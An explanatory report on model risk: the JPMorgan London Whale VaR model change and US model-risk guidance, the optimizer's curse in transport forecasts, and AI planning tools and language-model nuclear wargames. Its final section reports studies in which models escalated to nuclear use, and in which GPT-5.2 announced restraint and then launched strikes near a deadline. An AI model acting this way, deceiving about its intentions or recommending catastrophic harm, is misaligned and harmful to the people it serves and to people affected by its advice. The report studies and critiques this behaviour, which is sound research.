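The office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. In mid-January the portfolio pushed both the office and the bank over their limits. The bank's chief risk officer asked the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, to raise the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month, and mentioned that an improved model was coming. Dimon replied, "I approve." When the new model took effect at the end of January, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions.

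Halving the measured risk while keeping the limit is equivalent to doubling the limit. If the ratio between the two models had stayed the same, the office could have taken risks that the old model would have measured at $190 million. A senior manager would have had to approve raising the limit that far openly, but the new model had the same effect while looking like a technical improvement.

The people whom the model constrained had helped to change it. The task force found that a trader responsible for the portfolio thought the old model overstated its risk, and that a mathematician in the same office built the replacement. The mathematician had never built a VaR model before and did not get the extra help he requested. The trader may have been sincere, and even right that the old model was too cautious. But a trader who is over the limit has much more reason to look for errors that overstate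 risk than for errors that understate it.

### Spreadsheet errors and a weak review

The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied figures from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to measure how much a rate had changed by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the two calculations are:

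intended: 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%

actual: 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%

The error was to divide by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved every movement it affected and made the market look less volatile than it was. The task force thought the error had probably lowered the VaR but could not establish by how much, partly because it did not know whether every contract was affected.

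JPMorgan had a separate group to review models. This group had noticed the manual spreadsheets and called them "error prone", but it approved the new model on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation. It did not check whether the office had done so. The model also priced the contracts with a program that the same mathematician had written and the group had never reviewed. The group believed that the model used an approved commercial program.

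The group accepted only limited back-testing, which compares a model's daily figures with actual gains and losses. This form of validation can expose an error of this size quite quickly. If daily results follow a bell curve and a model reports half the true VaR, losses will exceed its figure on about one day in five, instead of one in twenty. Over 40 trading days, that is about eight days instead of two.

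Back-testing a model on live trading also depends on accurate records of profit and loss. The subcommittee found that the traders began valuing their contracts too favourably during the first quarter, which hid some of their losses. A back-test using those values would have made the model look better than it was.

### How much the model contributed

Nobody can show that the old model would have stopped the trades. Between January and April 2012, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, and managers let the trading continue. They had responded to the January breach by raising the limit, and they might well have done so again.

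In early 2012 another of the bank's models, which estimated extreme losses over a year, put the portfolio's potential loss at $6.3 billion. The office's chief market risk officer said the results looked like "garbage". The final loss was at least $6.2 billion, but the close match is partly luck, because the model estimated losses in an extremely bad year and did not forecast 2012 specifically. Staff at the office questioned this model but accepted one that gave a low figure, without properly testing either.

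The new model probably did more to delay scrutiny than to cause the trades. In April 2012 the bank told investors that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter, without mentioning that the model had changed. On 10 May it announced a trading loss of about $2 billion, returned to the old model and corrected the average to $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* recorded concern that the risks had not been adequately disclosed to investors.

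Several people were held responsible for the loss. The head of the office left, the board halved Dimon's pay for 2012, and the bank paid over $1 billion in penalties. In a statement reported by ABF Journal (2013), the bank said that Dimon bore "ultimate responsibility". In July 2012, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems poor. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, was sceptical of the task force's independence because its views on Dimon's role matched Dimon's own. The penalties and departures were mainly for the trades, the false values and the failure to report problems, and it is less clear that anybody was held responsible specifically for approving the model.

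### The 2011 guidance on model risk

A year earlier, in April 2011, two American supervisors had issued joint guidance to prevent this kind of failure. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defined model risk in the guidance, known as SR 11-7, as the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused models. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, including those under development. People with no stake in the result were to validate each model, and the board and senior managers were responsible for making the system work.

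The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. This required incentives, competence and influence. A review falls short if the reviewer's bonus depends on the trading desk, if the reviewer doesn't understand the model, or if managers can ignore the reviewer's objections.

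The guidance described the pressure at work in JPMorgan's office. It warned that users' challenges to a model tend to be one-sided, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

JPMorgan had much of the structure the guidance called for, including a review group outside the trading office. But the reviewers did not know which pricing program the model used, so they could not judge it properly. They saw that the spreadsheets were risky but let the bank start using the model before anyone had fixed them. A bank can meet a requirement for independent review even if its reviewers are unable to reject a model.

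The office's own risk managers were in a weak position too. The office had no chief risk officer of its own until January 2012, the month of the breach, and the subcommittee found that its risk committee had met only three times in 2011. The OCC had helped to write the guidance, but it did not investigate the repeated breaches. Nothing in the process prompted anyone to ask the obvious question of why a new model had halved the office's estimated risk just after it exceeded its limit. Running the old and new models side by side for a few months would have kept the difference between their estimates visible.

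### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter and looser guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and now describes it as the work of people with enough expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes. It describes a model inventory as "common industry practice".

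The largest change is in enforcement. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the new guidance, though they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. This could weaken reviewers inside banks. Under the old guidance, a reviewer could warn impatient traders that examiners would object to a hasty approval. Now a reviewer can make that argument only if the approval could lead to unsafe practices or break the law.

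The agencies also wrote that good validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how a bank organises its risk staff. JPMorgan's case partly supports them, since its separate review group did a poor job. But an examiner can check who a reviewer reports to much more easily than how rigorous the review was. The new guidance's passages on developing and using models encourage managers to question unexpected results, but omit the old warning that users seldom question results that benefit them.

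The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's faulty division was simple spreadsheet arithmetic, but it was part of a value-at-risk (VaR) model, which the definition covers. A bank that applied the exclusion to each spreadsheet separately could still miss such an error.

### What supervisors say about generative AI

The April guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies explained in a footnote that both are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to use their general risk management to choose suitable controls. Simpler AI models, such as a system that only scores loan applications, remain covered. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, also promised that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. *Regulators'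 guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objected that bankers would have to work out the rules for agentic AI themselves.

By June, examiners were asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC published a framework for those examinations. It uses the term "super intelligence", which a recent executive order introduced for what officials had called artificial intelligence. The framework mainly addresses generative and agentic systems, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out.

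In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need closer control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may also consider how much authority a bank has handed over and how closely people supervise the system. Like a drafting tool, an AI scenario engine that ranks business strategies cannot move money, but it has far more influence than a drafting tool if the board always adopts its first choice.

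Several parts of the 2011 guidance reappear as suggestions in the OCC's framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a complete inventory, named executives accountable for each use, and testing whose independence depends on the stakes. According to the summary, the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. The OCC alone issued the framework, so it does not bind examiners at the other two agencies.

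The framework suggests that a bank should reassess a system after a "material change". At JPMorgan, the traders' office could get a lower risk figure only by building a new model and taking it through a review, which left records for investigators to find. Someone using a generative system may be able to get a more convenient answer by rewording the request, which a bank would miss if it reviewed only changes to the software.

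## Traffic forecasts and the overrating of top-ranked options

Promoters of a new railway have a reason to want a high passenger forecast, just as JPMorgan's traders had a reason to want a low figure from their model. Governments don't have enough money to fund every proposal, and a high forecast helps a project win approval. Researchers can check many traffic forecasts against actual results, because passengers can be counted once a line opens.

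### Forecast and actual traffic

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, did this for 27 railways and 183 roads, bridges and tunnels in 14 countries, all completed between 1969 and 1998. They took the forecast that officials had when they approved each project and compared it with traffic in the first year:

error = (actual traffic − forecast traffic) ÷ forecast traffic

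| | All 27 railways | Railways without two outliers | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | −39.5% | −51.4% | +9.5% |
| Projects more than 20% off | 85% | 84% | 50% |
| Projects more than 40% off | 74% | 72% | 25% |

The article's best-known figure, that planners overestimated rail traffic by 106%, is the −51.4% error measured against actual traffic instead of forecast traffic. If a planner expects 100 passengers and 49 arrive, the forecast was about double the actual number. The 106% figure leaves out two German railways that, to judge by their effect on the average, carried roughly twice their forecast traffic. Including them lowers the overestimate to 65%, which is safer to quote because the two excluded cases are the ones most favourable to the forecasters.

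Bangkok's planners expected 2.5 times as many Skytrain passengers as the line attracted, so it ended up with platforms too long for its shortened trains. Road forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In Denmark, the average error grew from 3% to 55% in about a decade, because forecasters had fitted their models to the oil crises of the 1970s and assumed that the slump in driving would last.

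In *Measuring Inaccuracy in Travel Demand Forecasting* (2005), Flyvbjerg argues that projects which start below their traffic forecast tend to stay below it. He is answering promoters who say first-year counts are unfair because a new line needs years to attract its passengers. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, Eurostar trains carried 45% of the passengers forecast for the first year. After 16 years, the Humber Bridge had about half its forecast traffic. These are selected examples, and Flyvbjerg concedes that few projects have both a forecast and a count for their fifth year.

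The sample isn't random either. The team considered 485 projects and rejected 275 because the traffic figures were adjusted or the error was measured differently. Flyvbjerg thinks the remaining projects probably make forecasters look more accurate than they are, since owners tend to withhold embarrassing figures. That is plausible, but 27 railways are a small basis for a general average. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all 27 runs from 19% to 60% below forecast.

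The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* later examined 1,291 road projects. *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* (McCahill, 2019) reports that actual traffic on these roads was on average 6% below forecast, and that the typical error in either direction was 17%, down from about 28% in the 1990s. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no improvement over their 30 years, but the two findings do not conflict, because only a tenth of the projects in the newer sample opened before 2003. The National Academies study also found that 95% of the forecasts were accurate to within half a lane, so a road forecast can miss by a fair margin and still lead engineers to build the right number of lanes.

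### Deliberate inflation or honest error

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that many rail forecasts were inflated on purpose. They argued that honest mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates, as the road errors did, and that forecasters who wanted to improve should have done so in 30 years. When they collected explanations for the errors, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common one for railways. They admitted that such explanations are weak evidence, partly because they could not always separate what managers said from what other researchers said about them.

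Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that one-sided errors do not prove that forecasters are dishonest. Completed projects can show such errors even when every forecaster is honest and the errors average zero across all proposals. Governments tend to approve the proposals that look best, and a disproportionate number of those have forecasts that were too high by chance. Nobody finds out which rejected projects had forecasts that were too low, because those projects are never built.

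To see how large this effect could be, they took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and had a simulated planner choose the 100 proposals with the highest ratio of benefits to costs. The planner overestimated the benefits of the chosen projects by about 15% when the errors had a typical size of 30%, and by about 30% when the typical size was 50%. Costs overran by similar amounts.

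Those results match the average cost overruns of 0% to 50% in the 21 earlier studies that Eliasson and Fosgerau cite. The results fit the rail passenger figures less well, since an overestimate of 65% or 106% is at least twice the simulated one. Larger errors or fiercer competition for funds could explain the difference. Selection has more trouble explaining the road figures, because it should have produced a shortfall there too, but traffic in the older sample exceeded the forecasts. Selection therefore probably explains part of the rail shortfall, and deliberate inflation likely explains some of the rest. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that the evidence of deception is substantial and deny only that a one-sided error proves it.

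Deliberate misrepresentation needs a different remedy, because better statistics will not help if a promoter wants a misleading number. Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed reviewing forecasts independently, publishing them, and making forecasters share the losses when their misrepresentation causes a shortfall. Such penalties are hard to apply, because ten years or more can pass between a forecast and the first traffic count. They would also punish some honest forecasters if officials treated every shortfall as evidence of deceit.

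### Why the top-ranked option disappoints

The effect of selection is not limited to transport. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that it arises whenever somebody picks the option with the highest estimate. Each estimate has two parts:

estimate = true value + error

Assume the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each option's error would average zero if analysts could repeat the study many times. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. They may or may not be the same option. The proof, as Ben-Haim (2019) sets it out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, needs only two facts:

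- The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, because the winner has the highest estimate of all.
- The winner's true value is no higher than the best option's true value.

Subtracting true values from estimates gives:

winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ best option's estimate − best option's true value

The right-hand side, the error in one fixed option's estimate, averages zero. The left-hand side, the overstatement of the winner, must therefore average zero or more. In practice, its average is above zero whenever errors are large enough to change which option wins.

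The overstatement grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent, it averages 0.56 of the error's standard deviation for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread. In a bell curve, about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Real differences between the options reduce the overstatement, but by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their paper gave 0.22 for three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart. After a reader noticed a mistake in the simulation, their 2007 correction raised the figure to 0.54.

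Now suppose that a ministry compares projects whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The model's errors are independent of the true values and of each other, with a standard deviation of 20. Independent spreads combine by their squares, so the estimates have a standard deviation of:

√(10² + 20²) = √500 ≈ 22.4

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner appears to be worth 100 + 1.54 × 22.4, or about 134. But only 100 of the 500 under the square root comes from real differences between projects. On average, then, only a fifth of the winner's 34-point lead is real, and the project is truly worth about 107. The same calculation works for longer lists:

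| Projects compared | Winner's estimated value | Winner's true value | Overstatement | True value of the best project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 134 | 107 | 27 | 115 |
| 100 | 156 | 111 | 45 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 172 | 114 | 58 | 132 |

By comparing 1,000 projects instead of ten, the ministry gains about 7 points of true value, but the stated value rises by 38, so most of the apparent improvement is error. The project it chooses also falls further short of the best one on the list, which the model is too inaccurate to identify.

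### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. When both spreads follow bell curves, this means moving every estimate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

corrected value = average + k × (estimate − average)

k = true spread² ÷ (true spread² + error spread²)

In the example, k is 100 ÷ 500, or one fifth. An estimate of 172 becomes 100 + 72 ÷ 5, or about 114, which is the winner's true value on average. Every estimate's distance from 100 shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same and the ministry would still choose the same project, but it would not pay 150 for it.

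The correction can change the ranking when some estimates are less precise than others. Suppose project A is estimated at 130 with an error spread of 20, and project B at 115 with an error spread of 5. The formula keeps one-fifth of A's lead over the average of 100 and four-fifths of B's, so A falls to 106 and B to 112. A ministry that ranked the raw estimates would have favoured A, despite its less precise estimate.

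The formula requires both spreads, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get them. The ministry can see that its estimates have a spread of about 22, but not how much of that is error. If the analyst swapped the two spreads, using 20 for the true values and 10 for the errors, the swapped figures would fit the estimates equally well. The correction would then keep four-fifths of the lead and value the winner among 1,000 options at 158 instead of 114.

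Ben-Haim instead proposes setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the project that could tolerate the largest error, relative to its error spread, before falling below that minimum. With a minimum of 105, A can lose 25 points, or 1.25 times its error spread, while B can lose ten points, or twice its error spread, so B is safer. If the ministry needs at least 120, only A qualifies. This method does not require knowing the spread of true values, but the analyst must still judge which estimates are rougher.

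### Errors that the options share

In the example, each project's error was also assumed to be independent. But estimates from one model often share an error, such as a growth rate that is too high for every road. Smith and Winkler point out that shared error reduces the optimizer's curse, because raising every estimate equally doesn't change their ranking. If all the error in the example were shared, the ranking would be perfect and the winner of 1,000 would have a true value of 132. Shrinkage based on independent errors would wrongly reduce that figure to about 106.

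The shared error remains, however. If the model adds 30 points to every estimate, comparing the projects won't reveal it. An analyst who takes the average from the same model's estimates will carry the full 30 points into the corrected values.

A model may also systematically overrate one type of choice, and a search will then select the choices it overrates most. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this with a method for assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They simulated a population in which no assignment could do better than chance. The method used a predictive model to choose assignments and model predictions to evaluate them, and its estimated employment gain was about 60%. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

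Bastani and colleagues showed that a large false gain can appear despite the usual safeguards, even if the model predicts accurately on fresh data and analysts train separate models for choosing and evaluating. Accuracy tests mostly cover the kinds of decision people made in the past, while the search moves towards unusual decisions, where the model's errors may be larger and may all be in the same direction. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies with this kind of model.

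A false gain in the simulation does not mean that the gains estimated for real refugees were false. After seeing the criticism, one of the refugee research teams developed estimates that do not depend on a predictive model. These use only past cases in which the actual decision matched the new policy, weighted by how likely that decision was. This works best when officials assigned people at random, but ministries rarely choose railway projects at random.

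### Reference-class forecasting

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend a more practical method, reference-class forecasting, based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work. Planners find a group of similar past projects, check how they turned out, and place the new project within that range. For a metro with a forecast of 20 million passengers, they could use the 27 railways in the study. These carried about 40% fewer passengers than forecast on average, and two-thirds of them fell even further short. Applying the average would reduce the metro's forecast to 12 million.

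Kahneman saw the need for this while helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. His team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked how similar groups had fared, the team's expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

The method avoids the main difficulty with shrinkage because planners do not need to know how much of the past error came from optimism, selection, shared assumptions or deceit. The errors recorded for completed projects already include the effects of all four. But the method requires reliable figures from enough comparable projects, which a new technology will lack. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that reducing every forecast by the same percentage makes the budget more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. Promoters who expect the reduction may also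 inflate their forecasts to offset it.

Past errors are a good guide only if the earlier choices were made from a similar number of options. In the worked example, a ministry that had always compared ten projects would learn to subtract 27 points from the winner. If it then compared 1,000 with the same model, it would need to subtract 58. AI tools that produce thousands of plans an hour could make this mismatch common, since few organisations have a record of choosing from lists that long.

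## AI in military planning trials and wargames

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of short experiments called DASH, in which software teams spent about two weeks building AI planning tools and then tested them alongside military planners. In the second experiment, DASH-2, each tool had to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

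Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports another comparison from Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project. People wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. But he said some of the tools' plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather, so catching them took more expertise.

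Henley judged the tools to be about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Of the 6,000 plans produced in an hour, 1,800 would be invalid at 70% and 600 at 90%. An officer who spent one minute on each plan would need 100 hours to check them all, so in practice officers would read only the plans at the top of the list. Some errors raise a plan's ranking. A plan that ignores bad weather leaves out the delays and extra aircraft that bad weather requires, so it looks better than a plan that includes them. Errors of this kind add to the optimizer's curse.

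### The 97% result

DASH-3, held in September 2025, involved harder problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

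Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that a viable plan is one that could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. The score does not measure whether the plan would beat an enemy. Henley also compares the best tool with people in general, without giving scores for the other tools or the best human planners.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the human planners unfamiliar problems and little time. Most had trained for air operations, and one airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. They normally worked with classified networks and data, but the experiment used unclassified substitutes so that companies could take part. A planner with familiar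 equipment might have scored well above 48%.

People and tools received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. But the company behind the best tool had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The times of 19 minutes and one minute do not include this preparation, which would have to be repeated whenever the data changed.

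Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing a plan that units can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and errors were independent, about 67% of plans would have no mistakes. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. One participant described some of the results as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

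The DASH-3 simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. DASH-3 therefore could not properly test whether the tools still made the weather mistakes they had made in DASH-2.

Even so, the best tool's result is impressive. The tool had not seen the data before either, and it kept track of every fuel limit and missile range, while people under pressure forgot some. The experiment is good evidence that software can quickly combine many known constraints once someone has prepared the information.

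### Planning tools in late 2026

The Pentagon is already applying such tools to broader questions. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a contract for a prototype planning system called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system would include software from Anduril and Microsoft and would go first to the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Defense One (2025) listed Thunderforge's purposes as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". These tasks are much less clearly defined than matching weapons to targets.

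By October 2026 both commands were using Thunderforge, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article about a Scale AI e-book. It also reports that a defence research organisation found planning teams completed "mission analysis" 36% faster with AI, with results at least as good. Neither this summary nor the advertisement for the e-book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, names the organisation, so the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim. If the figure is right, AI saves planning teams far less time than DASH-2's roughly 400-fold increase in speed would suggest. Planners probably spend much of their time reading, discussing and agreeing, which writing options faster does not shorten.

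The Pentagon has continued to buy AI software. In May 2026 it raised the value of a Scale AI contract for sifting data and assisting decisions from $100 million to $500 million (Bloomberg, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). In June it launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders within seconds. People still select the targets. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such software.

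Richards and Arrington think these tools could allow smaller headquarters, with fewer people producing information but nearly as many coordinating it and taking responsibility for it. They warn that a small staff may not cope when a network link fails or a senior officer is lost in a crisis. A smaller staff would also have less time to check what the software recommends.

The Air Force also plans to use AI in wargames, in which players make decisions for each side in an imagined conflict. In November 2025 it asked companies for AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a game. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said that the tools for exploring American courses of action "apply equally well" to the enemy side (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). But if one tool both writes a plan and plays the enemy, the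 simulated enemy may share the plan's errors and fail to expose them. Niewood acknowledged that real adversaries may think differently.

*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute, describes a wargame whose designers described the enemy to the AI themselves. In November 2025 the institute set NATO defence attachés against an AI-run Russian team in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The team used an ordinary commercial system, guided by weights the designers chose to reflect Russian priorities and limits on escalation. Such a game can show how people respond to the designers' idea of Russia, but not whether that idea is right. The KGB's list of warning signs had a similar weakness because it partly mirrored Soviet planning.

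### AI players in nuclear crises

Researchers have also had AI play every side in a wargame. A study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), also presented in a Stanford HAI policy brief, drew wide attention to the risk of escalation. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), in each of the study's games one of five language models played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All the models escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. The worst was a version of GPT-4 trained without human feedback.

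*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports a more elaborate test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two imaginary nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Each turn, a model first assessed the situation, then predicted its opponent's next move, and finally announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides acted at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, of which eight were concessions or withdrawals, one was a return to the starting position, and the rest ranged from diplomatic protest to full nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the model had chosen.

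In 12 games the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The other nine had no deadline of their own and could run for 40. The results differed sharply:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All games against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

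Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and kept to it, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then, just before the end, chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which the game's accident rule turned into full nuclear war. Gemini, its opponent, had predicted a conventional attack. If GPT-5.2 had been tested only without a deadline, it would have looked reliably cautious.

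Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 20 of 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2 playing against itself. The count includes every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher options are threats, so actual use may have been slightly less common. Full nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule and once by choice. No player chose any of the eight concessions.

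### Rules that rewarded escalation

Payne's rules explain part of this. After each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright if it gained enough territory. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won. Every concession had a negative value, so choosing one widened the gap and gave the other side more territory.

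The values on the ladder made nuclear weapons attractive. Major conventional operations counted as 80, all-out conventional war as 100 and a limited nuclear strike as 450. Against an opponent at 80, moving to all-out conventional war opened a gap of 20, while a limited nuclear strike opened a gap of 370. Under another rule, threats against cities counted at a much lower level until either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models received descriptions of the options without these numbers, but they could track changes in territory during the game. Nuclear fighting destroyed both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won.

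The scenarios also pushed the players toward escalation. One included a warning that backing down would cause their allies to defect. Another, about an expected nuclear attack, included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction," which in effect told any player that believed it to strike first. However, King's College London's *Shall we play a game* points out that the models had also been reminded how devastating nuclear war would be.

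Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines is also hard to judge, because the games with deadlines had different stories, including the expected attack and a plot to overthrow the government. GPT-5.2 may have responded to the deadline, to the higher stakes or to both. Payne thinks the deadline mattered more, because the change appeared across several scenarios. That is plausible, but running the same stories with and without a deadline would test it directly.

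The rules cannot explain everything, because models playing under the same rules behaved differently. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only 17% of its games. In one alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond talk of nuclear weapons, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini reached threats against cities in the same crisis. The study is therefore good evidence that models differ and that a model's behaviour depends on the situation, but weak evidence about how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

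### Games that found a way out

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same escalation but did not see it at first. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. In the first version of the game, the players held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

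League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so chance could explain some of the difference. Their design also differed from Payne's in two ways. In the first two versions the players set their own goals, and in all three they described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The studies compare as follows:

| | Players set their own goals | Designers set goals or a rule for winning |
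|---|---|---|
| Players describe their own moves | League and Dawson, first two versions: no war | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use |
| Players choose from a menu | Not tested in these studies | Rivera and colleagues: escalation, rarely nuclear use. Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |

The top row suggests that a goal can lead to nuclear use without a menu. Whether a menu makes escalation more likely is unknown, because one cell is empty and the studies used different models and scenarios. League and Dawson propose settling this by playing one scenario with one fixed model in all four combinations. They think a few hundred games would be enough, which is a small effort given the importance of the question.

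Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had offered a different explanation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting a defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data. But if these texts were enough to cause escalation, League and Dawson's first two versions should have escalated too. Both explanations could be partly right, since an order to win may lead a model to draw on the most common writing about how to win.

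Running more games with the same model would not settle the matter either. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight.

The largest set of answers, about 380,000, comes from a simpler test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 151 short scenarios to eight models. The research team included staff of Scale AI, which builds Thunderforge. The models chose from a fixed list of answers to each question, and the questions were not part of a game that anyone could win. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

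That seems to contradict Payne's 95%, but Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. One of Payne's games contained about 31 choices on average. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one strike would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

Counting whole games therefore explains much of the gap. The rest could come from the rules, the stories, the models or the way each side's escalation provokes the other's.

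### What users can change

Elbaum and Panter showed that users without technical training can reduce escalation. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, to rebuild part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, and ran it ten times for each change. One change lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Another added fewer than 50 words asking the model to consider how to de-escalate before it acted.

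| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Lower temperature | 3.33 | 48% |
| Request to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

When asked to consider de-escalation, the models no longer launched nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of these models in national security are premature.

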